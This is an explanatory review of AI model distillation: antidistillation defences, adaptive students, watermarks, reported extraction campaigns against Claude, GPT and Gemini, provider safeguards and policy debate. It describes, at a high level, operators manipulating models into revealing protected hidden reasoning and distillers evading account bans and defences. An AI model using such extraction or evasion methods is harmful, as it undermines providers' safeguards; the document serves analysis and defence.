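Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, object that existing methods overlook how easily people can spot the alterations. Customers who notice them will trust the model less, and a distiller who notices them knows to respond. Ma and colleagues' figures support this for antidistillation sampling. The model that graded their traces for naturalness gave text produced with this method 2.3 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for unaltered text.

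Savani is one of Hartman's co-authors, so the criticism comes partly from the inventors of the method. Their answer is to change less of the text. They prove that if a provider adds random noise to the logits at k positions, with an expected total squared size of σ² at each, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution is at most

kσ² / 2

Altering 10 tokens instead of 1,000 lowers this limit by a factor of 100. The limit is only a rough guide to what a reader would notice, because a single absurd word can reveal the defence.

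TraceGuard, a method from Hartman and colleagues, alters a few whole sentences in a model's reasoning trace. It targets sentences that plan the next step or express doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", because earlier research found that they have an outsized influence on the final answer. Hartman and colleagues report that students learned less from the altered traces than from unaltered ones, and that the method was competitive with antidistillation sampling on measures of detectability.

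A provider could also alter text only for accounts it suspects of distillation, which would spare most customers. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) use steering vectors to push the teacher into one of four styles, such as heavy jargon or a habit of following a wrong path before correcting itself. The style varies from request to request. They report that this consistently weakened students from several model families and required little computation. Unlike a ban, altered text doesn't immediately alert distillers that they have been caught, so they may go on paying for poor data.

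The scheme requires the provider to identify distillers reliably, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume it can already do. A customer flagged by mistake would receive digressions and dead ends without being told why.

### Students that adapt

Most tests of these defences assume that the distiller trains on the text as received. Allouah and colleagues compared a student trained this way with one that adapts to the defence. They also tested their own defence, Product-of-Experts, which needs less computation. It blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy student, steering the teacher away from text to which a weaker model would assign very low probability. The table gives their GSM8K results.

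| Teacher's text | Teacher's score | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, about as much as it lowered the teacher's. On MATH, adaptation reduced the student's loss from 6 points to 2. In both cases, adapting removed most of the protection. Allouah and colleagues tested only a simple form of adaptation, so they regard their figures as a lower limit on what a determined distiller could recover.

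Two other groups reached similar conclusions about the same defence. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that it could cut a student's accuracy by about 40% or by only a few per cent, depending on what they assumed the distiller could do. Javaheri and colleagues found that at low and moderate strengths its effect nearly vanished after the student was trained further with reinforcement learning. Even their low setting reduced the teacher's accuracy by a tenth, which they think is too much for a commercial service.

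Ma and colleagues tested trace rewriting against two kinds of adaptive student, and both did even worse than an ordinary student. Allouah and colleagues used a different kind of adaptive student, so the results don't contradict each other. Adaptation would also help little if the rewriting had removed most of the reasoning, because little would be left to recover.

Libon and colleagues worry that testing a defence only against a weak distiller could give providers and lawmakers false confidence. Some defences are already in use. They cite an account of leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to that account, the API adds made-up tool definitions to the hidden prompt of some sessions.

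### Proving it afterwards

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text that a provider can later look for in a suspected student. It doesn't stop anyone from training on the text, but it may show that they did.

Ma and colleagues compared five kinds of mark. Their own mark plants a meaningless association, such as "x137 = 666", in 10% of the traces. The provider then gives the suspected student the first half of the association and checks whether it supplies the second. The table shows how often each mark was found with 20 test questions, over 100 trials per student. The three figures are for Llama students with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen student with 1.5 billion. A false alarm means finding the mark in a model that never trained on the marked text.

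| Mark | Detection rate | False alarms | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping in chosen synonyms | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 99% | 89% |
| A secret wave pattern in the probabilities | 6%, 4%, 8% | 16%, 13%, 7% | 69% |
| Favouring tokens from a secret list | 0%, 0%, 88% | 0%, 1%, 0% | 71% |
| Planted message, earlier method | 100%, 52%, 100% | 2%, 0%, 0% | 89% |
| Planted message, Ma and colleagues | 100%, 99%, 100% | 2%, 0%, 0% | 91% |

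The test for the synonym mark came back positive almost every time, whether the mark was there or not, so it can't serve as evidence. The planted messages survived distillation much better. Ma and colleagues' mark also remained detectable after three attempts to remove it, all of which lowered the student's mathematics score.

The inventors of the winning method reported these rates themselves, which is one reason for caution. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The trials repeated the test on the same few models with different questions, so they are weak evidence of how often it would wrongly flag another developer's model. The mark also makes the output worse for some customers, since one in ten would find a stray, meaningless equation in the reasoning.

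The comparison may also underrate the secret-list method, because its signal grows with the amount of text examined. Suppose the list covers a quarter of the vocabulary and a student trained on marked text picks from it 26% of the time. In 2,000 tokens, the student would use 20 more listed tokens than expected, which is about the size of chance variation. In 200,000 tokens, it would use 2,000 more, which is ten times the chance variation. Diao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sander and colleagues in which such marks remained detectable in students even when only a small part of the training data was marked.

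Even a reliable mark shows only that a student trained on the teacher's text, not how the student's developer obtained that text. People post chatbot conversations online, so a developer who collects web pages could train on marked text without sending the provider a request.

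## What did known distillation campaigns collect, and what reduced them?

In the distillation campaigns that providers have described, distillers collected text, some of it reasoning. There is no public evidence that they collected log-probabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made hidden reasoning much harder to extract, but their figures don't cover what distillers learn from ordinary answers.

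### What the campaigns asked for

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading against written criteria, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
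| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools or operate a computer, coding, data analysis, image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordination of several tools |

MiniMax sent almost four-fifths of the requests. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

DeepSeek sent about 1% of the requests, but some of them may have been unusually valuable. It had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. Each grade may be only one number, but a developer can use many of them to decide which of a student model's attempts to reinforce. Hong and colleagues' student model gained far more from its teacher's grades than from imitating the teacher's solutions.

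All of this is text. Anthropic doesn't mention log-probabilities in its account, and its OpenAI-compatible interface doesn't supply them.

Google also reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accused Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies Anthropic had named of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

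The agencies say the companies took material including written reasoning, software engineering, mathematics, legal work and customer service dialogue, all of which a student model can learn from text. Some of the models the agencies name, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, offered log-probabilities, so a distiller could have saved them along with the answers. The agencies also name GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose logits and reasoning API restrictions could not hide.

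In the advisory, the agencies date DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they say it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September 2025. This error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which teacher trained which student, though it doesn't undermine the whole accusation.

In July 2026, the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj wrote in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining either token-level probabilities or full hidden reasoning. This still seems true of the probabilities. The claim about reasoning looks out of date, because on 30 September OpenAI disclosed a campaign aimed specifically at its models' protected reasoning. The earliest activity it found was from the first week of July. The operators had manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without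 breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts before it cut the campaign off, according to Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Anthropic's report counted about a thousand times as many exchanges, but most of those were ordinary-looking requests for code or tool use, while OpenAI counted attempts to get at something it had hidden. The industry's Frontier Model Forum had already described copying reasoning as one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

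### How good the evidence is

Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a developer with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of the MiniMax campaign matched that company's published product plans. Anthropic hasn't released the data behind these claims. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI attributed parts of the campaign it reported to people associated with Moonshot without offering hard evidence. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the attribution on trust from companies that compete with those they accuse.

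China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US agencies' advisory the day after it appeared. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique. Anthropic and the US agencies call distillation itself legitimate, but they object to the false accounts, the evasion of regional restrictions and the breach of the providers' terms.

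### What the new defences achieved

Both companies now combine several kinds of defence:

- They restrict the reuse of hidden reasoning, so that it works only in the conversation that produced it and, on some Claude models, only for the account that produced it.
- They run classifiers, models that look for attempts to obtain reasoning and block them.
- They ban accounts, and Anthropic also tightens the usage limits of accounts that keep trying.
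- OpenAI trains its models to resist extraction.

The table shows the published results. The figures for extraction from earlier requests come from O’Shei, and those for the current request come from DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news item.

| Provider | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, with the earlier level set at 100 | 100 | 1 to 10 |
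| OpenAI | Success at extracting reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Success at extracting reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

In its October 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that early evidence showed a fall of around 90 to 99% in the "data harvested by distillers", a figure that describes real traffic. A passage quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) refers more specifically to the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The fall therefore seems to apply to reasoning and not to everything distillers collect.

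OpenAI's figures come from internal tests that compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), they are averages, so the most effective attack may have succeeded more often than the average. The tests also compared whole systems, so they don't separate the improvement due to model training from that due to the classifiers and other controls around the model.

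At a success rate of 0.2%, a distiller would need an average of 500 attempts for each success, compared with about two at 54%. At the rates in these tests, the 16,000 requests in the campaign that OpenAI disclosed would have produced about 8,600 pieces of reasoning at the old rate and 32 at the new one. Even at 0.9%, they would have produced only 144. Extra attempts also give the provider more chances to spot the account. The Chinese journalist 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack.

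### What the defences cost

Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, according to the same report. But an agent may send hundreds of requests in one job. If mistakes fell at random at a rate of 0.1%, a job of 500 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of at least one being wrongly flagged. Mistakes are probably not random, since some kinds of work look more like distillation than others, so most customers might never notice the filter while a few run into it repeatedly. Since 24 September 2026, customers have also had to pay for requests that these classifiers block.

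Some developers have to change their software. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that programs that shorten a long conversation or change an agent's tools partway through may now get an error. Developers can avoid the error by letting the API discard the affected reasoning, but the model then continues without it, which can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic introduced the restriction for new accounts first, because it saw the most abuse there, and applies it to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

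The company also gives up income. In October it said publicly that it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. It argued that other providers have an incentive to do nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

### What the figures leave out

A provider can count only the distillers it recognises. If known campaigns were extracting 100 units of reasoning and unknown ones another 20, cutting the known campaigns to 5 would reduce their extraction by 95%. But if the unknown ones continued unchanged, the total would fall from 120 to 25, or by 79%. New safeguards may also hinder unknown distillers, but nobody can check this from the published numbers.

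Counts of banned accounts are an even weaker guide, because a high count could mean either that enforcement is working or that banned accounts are easy to replace. OpenAI bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to DoNews. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, an online forum on law and policy. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

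A fall in extraction from Claude need not mean that developers are distilling less overall. Anthropic warned that distillers would turn to less protected models if other providers didn't adopt similar defences.

The largest gap in protecting a model's reasoning is that its ordinary answers remain available to copy. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges covered coding and tool use, where a finished program or a record of an agent's actions is useful for training even without the hidden reasoning. In Anthropic's own test, a student that learned from Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. One that learned from summaries scored 71.8%, so perfect protection of the full reasoning would have lowered the score by 8.6 points.

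### What governments have proposed

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation, on 23 April 2026. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, as quoted by the security association ASIS International, accused mainly Chinese entities of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and techniques to bypass safeguards. The memorandum previewed steps to help American companies defend themselves and hold the foreign entities accountable.

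A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorised distillation, partly through sanctions. The bill was still a proposal when Sokhansanj wrote about it in July, and the committee vote is its latest reported step.

The security agencies' September advisory recommends three actions to companies. The table shows where each of these measures would apply.

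| Measure | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Advisory: look for unusual prompts, accounts, networks and levels of use | Accounts and identity |
| Advisory: subtly change the answers given to suspected distillers | Outputs |
| Advisory: share information among model providers, cloud platforms and resellers | Accounts and identity |
| NSTM-4: help companies defend themselves and hold foreign entities accountable | Accounts and identity, penalties |
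| H.R. 8283: identify, punish and deter | Penalties, including sanctions |

Only one of these measures changes what a model returns, and the advisory's three recommendations don't include withholding log-probabilities. As already described, distillers can adapt to altered answers, and providers may suspect honest customers. The agencies write that Chinese companies already check the quality of the data they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

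Detection depends on who can see the requests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains the problem in its June 2026 paper *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities*. A provider sees nearly everything on its own API: prompts, payment details, internet addresses and patterns of use. But many customers reach the same model through a cloud company, and Amazon's cloud service promises not to share their inputs or outputs with model providers. A distiller who spreads requests over several platforms leaves only part of the evidence on each. Sharing more information would help connect that evidence, but it could weaken a privacy promise that honest customers rely on.

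Stricter checks on new accounts create a similar conflict. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that American companies had had mixed success in detecting misuse and must balance preventing it against keeping their products easy to access. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because distillers had used those routes most often. The extra paperwork may be an obstacle for students, researchers and small companies.

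### Whether copying answers is theft

Sokhansanj argues that existing law mostly doesn't treat distillation as theft, although the title of H.R. 8283 calls it that. A provider can't claim copyright in text that no human wrote. It would also struggle to call ordinary answers trade secrets, since anyone with an account can get them. Breaking the terms of service isn't usually enough for a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Supreme Court has read that law as depending on whether a user had a right to reach the information, whatever their purpose. Returning under a false identity after being cut off is more likely to break it.

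Sokhansanj wants the government to pursue fraudulent access rather than create new property rights in a model's answers, but concedes that the trade secret argument would be stronger if distillers were getting full hidden reasoning. OpenAI reported such a campaign two months later. By Sokhansanj's argument, a provider may have a better legal claim to reasoning it tried to keep secret than to the answers it sold.

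### How much distillation has contributed

The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing models. CNAS argues that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for capable companies in a fiercely competitive market to spend so much effort on something that didn't work. It also cites remarks by Chinese engineers about their industry's dependence on distillation, and measurements by the research group Epoch AI in which the technique improved models' scores on particular tests.

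The effort shows that the companies expected a benefit, and MiniMax's rapid switch to a newer Claude model suggests that it valued a better teacher. The effort doesn't show how large the benefit was, because even a small improvement would justify buying millions of answers if they cost little compared with training a strong model.

The volume of data is also less decisive than CNAS suggests. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of this would be "orders of magnitude" more than the roughly 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to train DeepSeek-R1, but a third is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, only about 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek accounted for just 150,000 of the exchanges. If these were of average length, they contained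 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 examples.

Sokhansanj takes DeepSeek's low count as a sign that distillation may matter less than people assume, since DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. The count is some evidence for this, but Anthropic counted only the requests to Claude that it had detected, and the US agencies say DeepSeek also drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok. Tokens are also a poor measure of value, especially for a company that used Claude to grade answers.

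Lambert objects more to the name given to the campaigns than to the claim that they helped. In *The distillation panic*, published on Interconnects, he argues that the offence is using false identities and evading safeguards to abuse an API, and that people should call it API abuse. Distillation itself is routine. Nvidia trained its Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open models, and Lambert's own institute used both open and closed models to build Olmo. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

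Lambert fears that a hasty law could make it risky for Americans to use Chinese open models. Universities and small companies depend on these models, and Lambert thinks replacements would take at least six months to build and win users. Lambert develops open models and so has a stake in this, just as Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in stronger protection. But the concern holds even if distillation is important, because a ban on the resulting models would affect their users as well as the companies that broke the rules.

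Lambert also relays investor Kevin Xu's argument that distillation may help American companies keep their lead. Developers who rely on copying might never learn the techniques they need to get ahead, so cutting them off could produce a stronger competitor in the long run. The argument is speculative and assumes that distillation has contributed a great deal.

The most direct way to measure what distilled data contributed to a Chinese model would be to train the model twice, with and without that data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the base model nor the data. Comparisons of existing models are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because programming is easier to copy or because Chinese developers chose to work harder on it.

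CNAS considers the evidence strong enough to act on now and recommends smaller controlled experiments to refine it. Sokhansanj would delay the stronger measures until the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has studied whether distillation adds to dangerous capabilities and whether freely downloadable models would help as much. They might for some skills, since Zhang and colleagues' Llama student did better in mathematics when trained on DeepSeek-R1's freely available reasoning than on reasoning reconstructed from a commercial model.
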